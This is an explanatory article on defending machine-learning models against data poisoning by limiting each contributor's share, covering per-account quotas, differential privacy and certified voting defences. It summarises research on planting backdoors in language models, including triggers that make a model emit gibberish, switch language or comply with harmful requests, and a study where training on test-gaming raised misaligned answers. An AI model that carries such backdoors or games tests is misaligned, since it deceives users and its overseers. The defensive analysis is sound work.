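# Limiting how much of a model's training data an attacker can supply

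## How outsiders come to supply training data

A machine-learning model learns from examples, and many developers get some of them from people they neither employ nor know. Email users report spam, customers leave ratings, phones and code editors send back usage records, and crawlers copy text from public web pages. An attacker who supplies enough of this data can make the trained model behave as they want, which is known as data poisoning. One family of defences limits how much any single party can contribute, through per-user caps, barriers to fake accounts, and checks on where data came from.

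Gmail's spam filter is one of the few documented targets of data poisoning. Users can correct the filter by reporting a message as "not spam", and between late November 2017 and early 2018 spammers made at least four large attempts to exploit this by reporting spam in bulk as legitimate mail. Bursztein, who worked on anti-abuse at Google, described the attempts in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018), but gave no figure for how much any of them changed the filter.

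His main advice was to sample training data so that no small group of users or network addresses accounts for a large fraction of it. A developer can do this by capping the number of examples from each user or by giving a user's reports less weight the more of them the user files. He also warned against relying too heavily on users' corrections and recommended testing the finished model before release. A cap hinders spammers, who need to submit many reports, but barely affects ordinary people, who correct a spam filter only now and then.

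NIST (2025), the US standards agency, differs slightly from Bursztein's first-hand account of the Gmail campaign, dating it to around 2016 and putting it at millions of emails. Its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning adds two other real cases. Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew it in less than 24 hours, after users had taught it to misbehave. The malware service VirusTotal misclassified a ransomware family after someone submitted many similar samples of it through a virus-sharing platform. All three systems kept learning from new data after release, which made the attacks possible. NIST attributes the small number of known cases to the difficulty of poisoning a model in practice, since the attacker needs some control over training. Firms also have little reason to publicise attacks on their own filters.

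### Training, fine-tuning and feedback

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until its outputs fit a set of examples. A spam filter is a classifier trained on messages labeled "spam" or "not spam". It learns a decision boundary, the line that separates one label from the other. Developers retrain such filters regularly because spam keeps changing.

Large language models are trained in several stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous collection of text, mostly from the internet. NIST cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters would need about 11 trillion tokens to make the best use of its computing budget. Fine-tuning continues the training on a far smaller and more carefully chosen set, such as example answers written by people. In the feedback stage, people compare or rate the model's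 outputs, and further training rewards the model for producing the kind they preferred.

Feedback can also come from ordinary use. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its suggestion model on whether users accept or reject the suggestions. That model handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor also uses users' responses as a training signal for another model and ships a new version of it as often as every five hours.

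The training stage matters to an attacker because fine-tuning datasets are much smaller than pre-training datasets. A hundred poisoned examples make up one percent of a fine-tuning set of ten thousand, but only a tiny fraction of a pre-training set. But outsiders can add to pre-training data just by publishing something, while fine-tuning data usually comes from people the developer has recruited.

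### What attackers want

NIST defines data poisoning as an attack in which the adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying examples. How visible the damage is depends on the attacker's purpose.

An attacker may want to make the model worse at everything. In an early demonstration against spam filters, researchers planted ordinary words from legitimate mail in messages labelled as spam, so that the filter began to block real correspondence. Such attacks tend to be easy to notice because they lower the standard measures of accuracy. NIST notes that the simplest method, mislabelling data, may also require control of a large percentage of the training set. The survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) counts up to 10 percent of the training set as a small amount of poison and up to 30 percent as medium, but even 10 percent is a lot of data for a product with millions of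 users.

The Gmail spammers wanted the filter to keep working for everyone else's mail while its decision boundary moved enough to let theirs through, which Bursztein calls model skewing. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), another survey, uses "targeted attack" for poisoning that causes errors on chosen inputs and preserves performance elsewhere. The vocabulary is not uniform, since *Wild Patterns Reloaded* describes general degradation, too, as a rotation of the boundary. The target can be a single file or a whole category of inputs, the case that *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) examines. NIST calls targeted poisoning notoriously hard to defend against and cites an impossibility result for the subpopulation version.

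A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is in the input. In BadNets, the 2017 experiment that introduced the idea, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed the labels on those images. The classifier learned to associate the patch with the false label and misclassified any image with the patch. In a language model, the trigger can be a word or phrase. The model performs normally on inputs without the trigger, so measuring its accuracy on clean data won't reveal the backdoor.

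Final testing is therefore a weak defence against the two less noticeable aims, which is a major reason to control what goes into the training data.

### The routes in

To limit contributions, a developer has to decide what counts as one contributor, which may be an account, a device, a network address, an organisation or a web domain. Much of the difficulty with limits arises because none of these is a person.

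Reports and ratings normally come from accounts. The developer can see an account, its past behaviour and its network address, but not whether one person runs fifty accounts. A limit per account also does little against a crowd. Bursztein relates that in 2017 a group of 4chan users left thousands of one-star ratings to drag down the CNN app's score in the Google and Apple app stores. If each rating came from a different account, a cap would have removed hardly any of them. Files that people upload to a malware-scanning service are similar, except that antivirus tools often assign the label. In that case, the uploader controls the example but not its label.

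Telemetry consists of records that a product sends back about its use, such as whether a programmer kept a suggested line of code. The contributor is an account or a device, which the developer can usually identify if the product requires a login. In March 2026 GitHub announced that from April 24 it would train its models on the prompts, outputs and code snippets of people who use the Free, Pro and Pro+ versions of Copilot, its coding assistant, unless they opted out. According to GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), it does not train on code stored in private repositories, but it can train on snippets from a session in one. The change excluded business and enterprise customers, so the training data collected under the new policy come from individual accounts, some of which are free to open, and not from the customers whom GitHub knows by contract.

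In federated learning, the training examples stay on users' devices. Each device, called a client, acts as a contributor by computing an update to the model, and a server combines the updates. The server can see which clients take part and, in the basic arrangement, what update each one sends. A malicious client can alter its update directly, without using false examples; NIST classes this separately as model poisoning. Many designs also add secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates. The US National Security Agency's *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance issued jointly with the FBI and other agencies, recommends secure multi-party computation, the wider family of such protocols, for this kind of training. This is sensible advice for privacy, but it also prevents the developer from seeing what each client contributed.

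On the open web, the contributor is a page or a domain. A crawler records its address, which alone does not identify who wrote the text or who controls the site today. If pages are selected by popularity, the users who determine that popularity are contributors too. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* describes how OpenAI trained its early language model GPT-2 on web pages whose links at least three users of the forum Reddit had interacted with, so a handful of accounts could nominate a page. The NSA guidance treats plain crawls as riskier than other large web datasets because they have no trusted curator and no recorded original version to compare the data with.

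Of the ways outsiders supply training data, contractors and purchased datasets probably give the developer the most visibility, because it knows which firm it is paying. But it may know much less about the individuals who write and rate answers for that firm, or about where a data vendor got its material. NIST points out that fine-tuning and feedback projects often recruit large numbers of participants on purpose, and a purchased dataset may itself come from a web crawl. A developer who starts from another company's trained model has a similar problem, since any poison in the original data can carry over. In both cases, the NSA guidance suggests having the supplier formally certify that its data contain no known compromised material.

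### Poisoned share and poisoned count

Two quantities describe how much training data an attacker has supplied. The poisoned share is the attacker's examples as a fraction of all the training data, by weight, where an example's weight is how heavily it counts in training. The poisoned count is the number of examples the attacker controls, whatever their weight.

If an attacker filed 100 of the 1,000 reports in a training set, and every report has a weight of one, the poisoned count is 100 and the poisoned share is 10 percent. The developer might then halve the weight of reports from very active accounts. If only the attacker's accounts qualify, the attacker's weight falls to 50 and the total to 950, for a share of about 5.3 percent. If 9,000 more honest reports then arrive, the share drops to 50 in 9,950, or about 0.5 percent, but the poisoned count is still 100.

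Bursztein advises limiting the share of training data that an attacker can supply. But the share may not be the right thing to limit, because in experiments about 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor in language models of quite different sizes.

### Differential privacy

One more idea recurs in this field, although its inventors had another purpose in mind. Differential privacy is a guarantee that the outcome of a computation would have been nearly as likely without any one person's data. Formally, let D₁ and D₂ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data. A process A is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every possible output O,

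P[A(D₁) = O] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D₂) = O].

The parameter ε (epsilon) limits how much one person's data can affect the result. When ε is close to zero, the two probabilities are almost equal. Developers achieve the guarantee by adding random noise, and a smaller ε requires more noise.

*Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail*, by the blogger Ted, illustrates differential privacy with a survey about drug use. Each respondent flips a coin and tells the truth on heads. On tails, the respondent flips again and answers "yes" or "no" according to the second coin. A drug user therefore says "yes" with probability 75 percent, and anyone else with probability 25 percent. The ratio is three, so e^ε = 3 and ε is about 1.1. A single answer reveals little about the person who gave it, but the totals are still useful. If 400 of 1,000 people say "yes", about 250 of those answers come from the second coin.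 The other 150 come from the roughly 500 people who told the truth, which puts the true rate near 30 percent. The protection weakens quickly as ε grows. At ε = 5, an observer who starts with a 10 percent suspicion that someone is in the dataset can end up 94 percent sure. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, by Near, Darais and colleagues, gives the traditional rule of thumb as ε of 1 or less.

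The same inequality limits poisoning. If the output is a trained model, one person's data cannot make any particular result more than e^ε times as likely, whether or not that person is honest. For this reason, NIST lists differential privacy among the proposed defences against targeted poisoning, but cautions that the resulting models may be less accurate. The guarantee covers only one contributor at a time. If an attacker has ten accounts and the system treats each as a separate person, the limit rises to e^(10ε). At ε = 1.1, that is roughly 3¹⁰, or 59,000, which is too high to offer useful protection.

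### Limiting supply and inspecting content

Besides limiting who supplies data and how much, a developer can examine the examples themselves and discard suspicious ones, whoever sent them. NIST calls this sanitisation. Some methods look for statistical outliers. An early method tested each example in turn and excluded it if adding it made the model less accurate. The NSA guidance likewise lists anomaly detection and data filtering separately from its recommendations on reliable sources and records of origin.

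The Gmail case shows why content alone is often not enough to identify an attack. A single "not spam" report on a doubtful newsletter could come from a spammer or from someone who likes the newsletter. Thousands of such reports from a few sources reveal the campaign, but a developer can see that pattern only by tracking contributors.

According to NIST, sanitisation works better when the attacker controls a relatively large fraction of the data than it does against small, stealthy attacks. A successful limit on supply pushes the attacker towards small amounts. A developer who sets such a limit therefore cannot count on content checks to catch what still gets through, and the limit has to be tight enough that the remainder does little harm.

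## Poisoned share and poisoned count: which one a limit must hold down

How tight a limit must be depends partly on whether the developer sets it as a share or a count, because a fixed share allows more poisoned examples as the dataset grows.

### Why the share came first

The case for limiting the poisoned share starts with averages. Suppose an app's rating is the mean of scores between 0 and 1, honest users give it 0.8 on average, and an attacker supplies 2 percent of all scores, all zeros. The new mean is 0.98 × 0.8 = 0.784, a drop of 0.016. In general, if the attacker's share is p, the honest mean is h and the attacker's mean is a, the overall mean is (1 − p)h + pa, which differs from h by p(a − h). Since a and h both lie between 0 and 1, the difference is at most p, however large the dataset is.

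In the late 1980s, Kearns and Li proved a comparable limit for classifiers. Suppose two rules for sorting mail disagree about only one kind of message, which makes up a fraction e of all mail. If an attacker supplies a share p of the training data, honest examples of that kind make up (1 − p)e of it. When p equals (1 − p)e, or e/(1 + e), the attacker can match each honest example with one labeled the opposite way, and the data then look the same whichever rule is correct. No learning method can guarantee an error rate below e unless the attacker's share is below e/(1 + e). That threshold is about 9.1 percent for an error rate of 10 percent and about 0.99 percent for 1 percent.

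Real systems have failed at much smaller poisoned shares than their error rates would suggest. Nelson and colleagues reported in 2008 that an attacker who controlled 1 percent of the training messages could make SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter, useless. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, adding 3 percent poisoned data to a set of film reviews raised a classifier's error from 12 to 23 percent despite a simple defence. The same defence worked well on two image datasets, so the harm from a given share varies a lot with the data.

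If the share is what counts, growth protects the developer, because honest data dilute the poison.

### A near-constant number of documents

Earlier work on pre-training assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1 percent. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million poisoned tokens, which few attackers could hope to place. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption for backdoors in language models.

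The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch. It used four model sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and trained each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the most out of a computing budget. It also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, which made eight set-ups in total. For each set-up, the team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data, and it ran every combination three times. The poisoned documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. As a sign of success, the team looked for a rise of more than 50 after the trigger in perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is.

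The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, and perplexity rose by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 percent of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 percent for the 13-billion-parameter model. If the poisoned share decided the outcome, the largest model should have needed about 22 times as many poisoned documents as the smallest.

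Larger models see more clean text but also learn more from each example, so these two effects could be cancelling out. The runs on half and double the usual data make this less likely. They varied the amount of clean text fourfold while keeping model size fixed, and the same number of poisoned documents still had much the same effect, so dilution seems to have mattered very little over that range.

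The team then continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, to plant a backdoor that makes it switch from English to German. With poisoned shares from 0.1 to 5 percent, success again followed the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. However, the attack needed more poisoned examples in total when they filled a large part of a batch, the set of examples a model processes before adjusting its parameters. In one test with fully poisoned batches of 1,024 sequences, the backdoor took about four batches, or some 4,000 sequences. The team suspects that a model needs a certain number of separate adjustments on poisoned data. The figure of 250 therefore applies to one simple backdoor with the poison spread thinly, as a developer should expect it to be after shuffling a large dataset.

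Fine-tuning gave the same pattern. The team planted a backdoor that made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples required. A curve fitted to these results puts the difference at three or four poisoned examples, though the team warns that other curves could fit similarly well. The team also planted the language switch in GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. It took 50 to 90 poisoned examples to push the attack's success rate above 80 percent, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Ninety examples are 9 percent of the smallest dataset and 0.09 percent of the largest.

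"Near-constant" refers to changes in the amount of clean data, and other settings can change the number considerably. On GPT-3.5-turbo, the number of poisoned examples needed to pass 80 percent rose from 20 to 90 when Souly and colleagues cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, to a sixteenth. This may matter for Bursztein's suggestion of giving heavy users' reports less weight. A lower weight shrinks the adjustment each report causes, so the attacker might need more reports even though the weighting leaves the poisoned count unchanged. But Souly and colleagues lowered the rate for all examples at once, so their result only hints at this.

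Backdoors also fade when training continues on clean data. In Pythia, the attack's success rate declined slowly over at least 1,700 further steps, at a speed that depended on how the team had mixed in the poison. In Llama, poison placed at the start of fine-tuning lost nearly all its effect after about 100,000 clean examples. Examples that directly contradict the planted behaviour work much faster. About 100 German questions with English answers brought the success rate on GPT-3.5-turbo below 30 percent, and a similar treatment brought Pythia's rate close to zero. In these tests, though, the team knew what it had planted. A developer who doesn't know the behaviour can't write examples against it, and has to hope that general safety training happens to include some.

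It is unclear how far the result extends. The largest model trained from scratch had 13 billion parameters, and the planted behaviours were simple. A more complex behaviour, such as getting an AI agent to take malicious actions in particular circumstances, might require more examples. The team also did not demonstrate a backdoor that is planted in pre-training and survives realistic safety training. The count covers only documents that end up in the training set, so it does not measure how many web pages an attacker would need to reach.

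### Damage to the model as a whole

A good backdoor doesn't change a model's ordinary behaviour, so these experiments have little bearing on attacks meant to make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) studied that kind of damage in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*. They trained language models of roughly 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text with varying amounts of poisoned text, and compared each with a clean model of the same size and training schedule. They measured the damage as Δ, the relative increase in perplexity on clean text. If the clean model has a perplexity of 20 and the poisoned one 21, Δ is 0.05.

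In their runs, the damage roughly followed a power law in the poisoned share ε:

Δ ≈ C · ε^a

The exponent a determines how much a developer gains by tightening a limit on the poisoned share. Cutting the share to a hundredth of its current level cuts the damage to a hundredth if a is 1, to a ten-thousandth if a is 2, and to a tenth if a is 1/2.

Conventional theory predicts an exponent of 2. A trained model is near a minimum of its loss, the measure of its errors, where the loss is nearly flat. A small poisoned share ε shifts the parameters in proportion to ε, and the damage grows with the square of that shift. But the measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they varied with model size and training time.

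The paper explains this with a simplified regression model in which rare examples carry much of the signal and the learner clips extreme values. The model's exponent is q/(q + 2) when each parameter depends on only a few examples and 2 − 2/q when each depends on a great many, where q describes how quickly extreme values thin out. For q = 2, these are 1/2 and 1. When many clean examples inform every parameter, they outweigh the poison everywhere. When only a few do, most parameters receive no poison, but a single poisoned example can badly distort the parameter it affects. Simulations of the simplified model matched both exponents. Applying the result to real language models depends on assumptions that the paper presents as modelling hypotheses, and it states that very small shares need further experiments.

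There is better evidence that the poisoned count governs backdoors than that the poisoned share governs general degradation. For a given model size, Halder and colleagues compared runs at matched points in training, so a run with ten times the share also had about ten times as many poisoned tokens. To separate the two effects, an experimenter would have to fix the number of poisoned tokens and add clean text.

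The arithmetic of averages still suggests that the share matters for general damage, and so does a result from Souly and colleagues. They planted a backdoor in Pythia with five fully poisoned batches, about 0.0035 percent of its training, but the poisoned model's accuracy on eight standard benchmarks stayed within one percentage point of the clean model's.

A plausible explanation for both patterns is that the attack's effect depends on the attacker's share of the examples that bear on a particular behaviour. Almost the whole dataset bears on general fluency, so honest text swamps a small amount of poison. If nobody else uses a trigger phrase, the attacker's share of the examples containing it is 100 percent no matter how much other text the developer adds, so only the number of those examples can vary. The Gmail spammers were probably in between, because honest users also reported on similar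 messages and their reports competed with the spammers'.

For a developer worried about backdoors, a percentage is therefore a poor limit on a growing dataset. A cap of 0.01 percent allows an attacker 10 examples in a set of 100,000 but 1,000 in a set of 10 million, well above the number needed to plant backdoors in these experiments. A cap on the count stays fixed as the dataset grows, and in a large dataset it also keeps the share small, since 100 examples in 10 million are 0.001 percent. In a dataset of 1,000, however, the same 100 examples are 10 percent, so small datasets need a cap on the share too. The count that matters is the attacker's total across all the accounts they control, so the developer still has to work out what quota to set for each account.

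### When clean data strengthen the poison

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which adding clean data made a fixed amount of poison start to work, whereas in the cases so far it was harmless at worst. They told Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept 5,000 lists, none containing a German word. Earlier research had found that a model can pick up traits from another copy of itself through such unrelated data. But when the team fine-tuned a fresh copy on the 5,000 lists, the copy never answered in German.

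The team then added 100,000 number lists that the ordinary model had written for users with other names or no name. After fine-tuning on the mixture, the model responded in German to 72 percent of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the control prompts.

Longer training might have explained the change, since more data means more training steps. The team checked this by training on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps as the largest mixture took, and the model still produced no German. With twenty times as many poisoned lists and no clean ones, the rate of German output was at most 4 percent. In a training set fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate peaked at 58.7 percent when 30 percent of the lists were poisoned, and fell to zero when all of them were.

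The effect also appeared in other settings. After training on 600 examples with archaic bird names, all addressed to Michael, the model adopted a 19th-century persona in at most 10 percent of its answers to prompts with the name Michael. Adding 20,000 examples with bird names still in use raised the figure to 71.9 percent. In a test on a small image classifier, the trigger was a white patch. The patch caused the planted error 9.8 percent of the time on kinds of digit that had never carried it in training. Adding 9,000 clean images of the digits used in the poison raised this to 60.5 percent, while adding 9,000 of other digits lowered it to 6.2 percent.

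The proposed explanation is that the poisoned data alone are ambiguous. Every poisoned example contains both the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name), so the model can link the German answers to either one. On this account, training favours the link to the task, so the behaviour stays hidden in ordinary conversation, where nobody asks for number lists. Clean lists show the same task without German answers, which makes the trigger the better predictor of them.

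They express this in a small regression model. Let n_p be the number of poisoned examples, n_c the number of clean ones, and q a value from 0 to 1 for how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one. The fraction of the behaviour that appears after the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)),

where a and c are constants that represent the pull of the original model. The authors choose a = 50 and c = 1,500 for illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean data, L is about 0.03. Adding 100,000 perfectly matched clean examples raises it to 0.76, while adding 100,000 unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03. However much clean data the developer adds, L cannot exceed 1/(1 + c/n_p), which depends only on the poisoned count. With 500 poisoned examples, for instance, the ceiling is 0.25. The formula is a simplification, and it does not explain why another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned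 to answer in German from 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean ones.

The effect appears only under fairly specific conditions. When the team removed the names, the German answers disappeared in all nine settings. Qwen3-8B also needed about 500 poisoned lists to show the effect, even with 100,000 clean ones. The clean data had to be of the same kind, since the model gave no German answers when general instruction data replaced the clean lists.

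In one experiment the last condition was less strict. The team fine-tuned the model on examples of gaming a test, with a prompt that asked for this, then measured how often it gave misaligned answers to other questions under the same prompt. With poisoned data alone, the rate was 6.7 percent. Adding closely matched clean data raised it to 15.7 percent, and adding Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, raised it to 9.7 percent. With mathematics problems added instead, it was 6.0 percent.

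Clean data can also weaken poison. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier work on the feedback stage in which poisoning less than about 5 percent of the preference data failed to plant a universal backdoor. In their own experiments, the effect declined again once the average batch contained less than one poisoned example. The amount and kind of clean data therefore matter more than a fixed threshold of 250 would suggest. The Llama experiments by Souly and colleagues could not have shown this, because they always included as many clean refusals of harmful requests as poisoned examples and varied only the ordinary instructions.

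A developer who trains a test model on a new contributor's data alone and finds nothing wrong may still get a backdoor after combining that data with everyone else's. Collecting more honest data of the same kind doesn't reliably fix this. These results come from small models and from poison that the researchers made themselves. Most of the experiments used a fine-tuning method that trains only a small set of added parameters, and none tested pre-training.

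### Certificates from a vote

Experiments like these show how many poisoned examples a particular attack needed, but a cleverer attacker might need fewer. Some training methods provide a certificate, which is a proof that no attack using up to a given number of poisoned examples can change a given prediction. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, obtained one by splitting the data, training a model on each part, and having the models vote.

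The developer divides the training data into k parts with a hash function, a fixed rule that turns each example into a number from 0 to k − 1, and trains a separate classifier on each part. The classifiers vote on the label of each new input, and a tie goes to the label that comes first in a fixed order.

The hash depends only on the example itself, so an attacker who inserts one example changes only one part. If training is deterministic, meaning that the same data always produce the same classifier, the other k − 1 classifiers stay the same, so inserting m examples can change at most m classifiers.

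Now suppose that label A wins with n_A votes and label B comes second with n_B. At worst, each changed classifier takes a vote from A and gives it to B, which narrows the lead by two. After m insertions the lead is still at least n_A − n_B − 2m. The prediction holds as long as this is positive, or zero if A wins ties. The number of poisoned examples that the vote survives is thus

- (n_A − n_B)/2, rounded down, if A wins ties;
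- (n_A − n_B − 1)/2, rounded down, if B does.

With more than two labels, the developer repeats the calculation for every rival and takes the smallest result.

Suppose a spam filter splits 100,000 reports into 200 parts of about 500 each and trains one classifier on each part. A message gets 150 votes for "spam" and 50 for "not spam", and ties go to "not spam". The formula gives (150 − 50 − 1)/2 = 49.5, so the verdict survives 49 poisoned reports. If those reports flip 49 classifiers, the vote is 101 to 99. One more flip makes it 100 to 100, and the message gets through. Deleting a report counts as one change, the same as inserting one, but altering a report counts as two because the new version may belong in a different part. The calculation is deliberately pessimistic in assuming that one bad report among 500 can flip a classifier's vote, which real attackers would often find difficult.

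The certificate is a count of poisoned reports, and more honest data do not automatically raise it. With 200 parts and the same rule for ties, even a unanimous "spam" verdict survives only 99 poisoned reports, whether the filter learns from 100,000 reports or 100 million. Dilution does help if the developer uses the additional data to create more parts, each training another classifier that votes. If a classifier needs about 500 reports to work well, 200,000 reports are enough for 400 parts. A vote with the same proportions then survives about twice as many poisoned reports, so the tolerated share stays roughly constant.

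*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if accurate prediction requires n clean examples, a training set of N examples can tolerate only on the order of N/n poisoned ones. The paper proves this in several cases but not in general. If the conjecture is right, training classifiers on separate parts of the data and having them vote is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that the classifiers learn from as few examples as possible.

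The need for examples also limits the method on harder problems. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could certify at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they could certify that share against only nine. A classifier probably needs far more photographs than digits to become accurate, so there are fewer accurate voters to form a solid majority.

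They also developed a version for attackers who can change labels but not the examples themselves. Each classifier learns from all the examples without their labels, but uses only the labels in its own part. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the original guarantee by training several classifiers on each example. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the certificates also extend to backdoors if the trigger cannot fool classifiers trained on clean data.

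The main drawback is that the spam filter above would need 200 classifiers for every message, each trained on only half a percent of the reports. That may be acceptable for small classifiers but looks impractical for large language models, where each voter would be a large model. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this in *Abstract Gradient Training* by certifying a single model. At each training step, their method calculates bounds on all the parameter values that any permitted poisoning could have produced. If every model within those bounds gives the same answer, that answer is safe. The bounds are conservative, so the method may fail to certify a prediction that is in fact safe.

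The voting argument also works if we count accounts instead of examples. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, the hash can be any deterministic function of a training example. If each report records who filed it, the developer can hash the account name instead of the whole report. Every report from one account then falls into the same part, so the account can change only one classifier, and the rest of the proof still holds. In the example above, a message with the same 150 to 50 vote would keep its classification despite 49 malicious accounts, however many reports each one filed.

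Very active accounts would make the parts uneven, and a quota on each account would help keep them balanced. As with differential privacy, the guarantee treats every account as a separate contributor, so its value depends on how much it costs one attacker to obtain fifty accounts.

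## Limits on how much each contributor can add

If no account can add more than c examples to the training data, an attacker with A accounts can add at most A × c. The main difficulty is choosing c, because the quota also discards data from honest people who contribute more than c examples.

### Applying a quota

A developer can apply the quota each time it prepares data for training:

1. Attribute every example to a contributor, such as the account that filed a report. Put examples without a known contributor in one pool and treat the pool as a single contributor. Otherwise an attacker could escape the quota by logging out.
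2. Remove duplicates among each contributor's examples.
3. If a contributor still has more than c examples, draw c of them at random and discard the rest.
4. Do the same for coarser groups, such as address ranges or organisations, with a larger quota for each group.
5. Train on what is left.

The second step compares only examples from the same contributor, because copies from different people carry information. If a thousand users report the same message as spam, deleting all but one report would throw away good evidence.

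The fourth step catches some attackers who spread their reports over many accounts. Suppose 200 accounts, each at a quota of 20, sit in ten address ranges. A quota of 200 per range reduces their total from 4,000 examples to 2,000. But a university or mobile network may put thousands of honest users in one range, who would have to share its 200 places. The account quota should come first, or one account with 10,000 reports could take most of the places in its range.

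*Bounding User Contributions* (Amin, Kulesza and colleagues, 2019) describes the standard approach as keeping each user's first examples, up to the limit, instead of a random selection. For a single account, this makes little difference to security because an attacker controls all of its examples anyway. Within an address range, however, keeping the first examples favours software that files reports faster than people can.

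Bursztein advises giving attackers who probe a classifier as little feedback as possible, and as late as possible. The same advice applies to quotas. If the product accepts reports over the quota as usual and the developer discards them later, the attacker doesn't learn what the quota is.

### A worked example

Let n_i be the number of examples from honest contributor i. If each of the attacker's A accounts fills its quota, the poisoned share after the cap is

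p = Ac / (Ac + Σ min(n_i, c)),

where the sum runs over all honest contributors, and min(n_i, c) is the smaller of the two numbers.

Suppose a spam filter learns from reports sent by a million honest users, of whom 900,000 send 2 reports each, 90,000 send 20 and 10,000 send 500. That makes 8.6 million reports. An attacker sends 10,000 reports from each of 200 accounts, or 2 million in total. Without a quota, the attacker supplies 2 million of the 10.6 million reports, or 18.9 percent.

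With c = 20, the honest total falls to 1.8 million + 1.8 million + 200,000 = 3.8 million, and the attacker's to 4,000. The poisoned share is 0.1 percent, but the developer has lost 56 percent of the honest data. The table below shows the results for other quotas. Its last column shows how many accounts an attacker needs to place 250 examples, the number of documents that planted a backdoor in the pre-training experiments by Souly and colleagues.

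| Quota per account | Honest reports kept | Poisoned count | Poisoned share | Accounts needed for 250 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 million (100%) | 2,000,000 | 18.9% | 1 |
| 500 | 8.6 million (100%) | 100,000 | 1.1% | 1 |
| 100 | 4.6 million (53%) | 20,000 | 0.4% | 3 |
| 20 | 3.8 million (44%) | 4,000 | 0.1% | 13 |
| 2 | 2.0 million (23%) | 400 | 0.02% | 125 |
| 1 | 1.0 million (12%) | 200 | 0.02% | 250 |

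A quota of 20 reports per account limits the attacker's share of the data far better than it limits the number of examples the attacker can place. The attacker would need about 44,200 accounts to regain the old share of 18.9 percent, but only 13 to place 250 examples. None of those 13 accounts has to send more reports than a fairly active honest user.

Lowering the quota from 2 to 1 halves the amount of poisoned data but leaves its share at 0.02 percent, because it also halves the honest data. At that point the poisoned share equals the attacker's share of accounts, 200 out of 1,000,200, and no quota can push it lower. A quota of 500 removes 95 percent of the poison without removing any honest data.

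### Weights, lotteries and time windows

A hard cap of 20 counts an account's twentieth report in full and ignores the twenty-first. Bursztein suggests decaying weights as an alternative, which makes the change gradual. For instance, an account's first report could have a weight of 1 and each later report 95 percent of the weight of the one before. The account's total weight then stays below 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, however many reports it files. In the worked example, this gives a poisoned share of 0.13 percent, close to the result of a hard cap of 20.

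This works only if each account's total weight has a ceiling. If the total instead grew with the square root of the account's number of reports, each of the attacker's accounts would have a weight of 100. The poisoned share would be about 1 percent and would keep rising as the attacker sent more reports.

Weighting keeps every report in the training set, including all 2 million poisoned ones. A developer worried about backdoors can instead use each report's weight as the probability of including it, so that a report with a weight of 0.3 has a 30% chance of being included. Each account then adds fewer than 20 reports on average.

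To estimate an average, the developer can also keep all of a heavy user's values but restrict their range. *Bounding User Contributions for User-Level Differentially Private Mean Estimation* (2025) proves that a rule of this kind minimises the worst-case error among the methods it considers. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and the limit on a user's total influence is 20, a user with 20 scores or fewer keeps the full range. A user with 500 scores gets a range of 20/500 = 0.04 around the middle, so the rule changes every score above 0.52 to 0.52 and every score below 0.48 to 0.48. This limits how much a user can lower the average by submitting many zeros, but it also pulls honest heavy users' scores towards the middle.

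A developer can also hold a lottery among accounts and train only on data from a random tenth of them. On its own, this leaves the poisoned share at 18.9 percent on average. Combined with a quota of 20, it cuts the expected poisoned count from 4,000 to 400, and an attacker who wants to place 250 examples needs about 125 accounts. A quota of 2 alone has the same effect on the attacker and keeps 2 million honest reports, while the lottery keeps only 380,000. But the lottery preserves the mix of casual and heavy users that remains after the quota of 20, so it might suit a developer with more data than it can use.

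Products that retrain continually usually need a quota per period. A limit of 20 reports a week per account stops any one account from adding a large number at once. But if the model learns from a year of data, an account that reaches the limit every week can add 52 × 20 = 1,040 reports, and 200 such accounts can add 208,000. A product with a weekly limit therefore also needs a quota that covers the whole span of the training data.

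### Choosing the number

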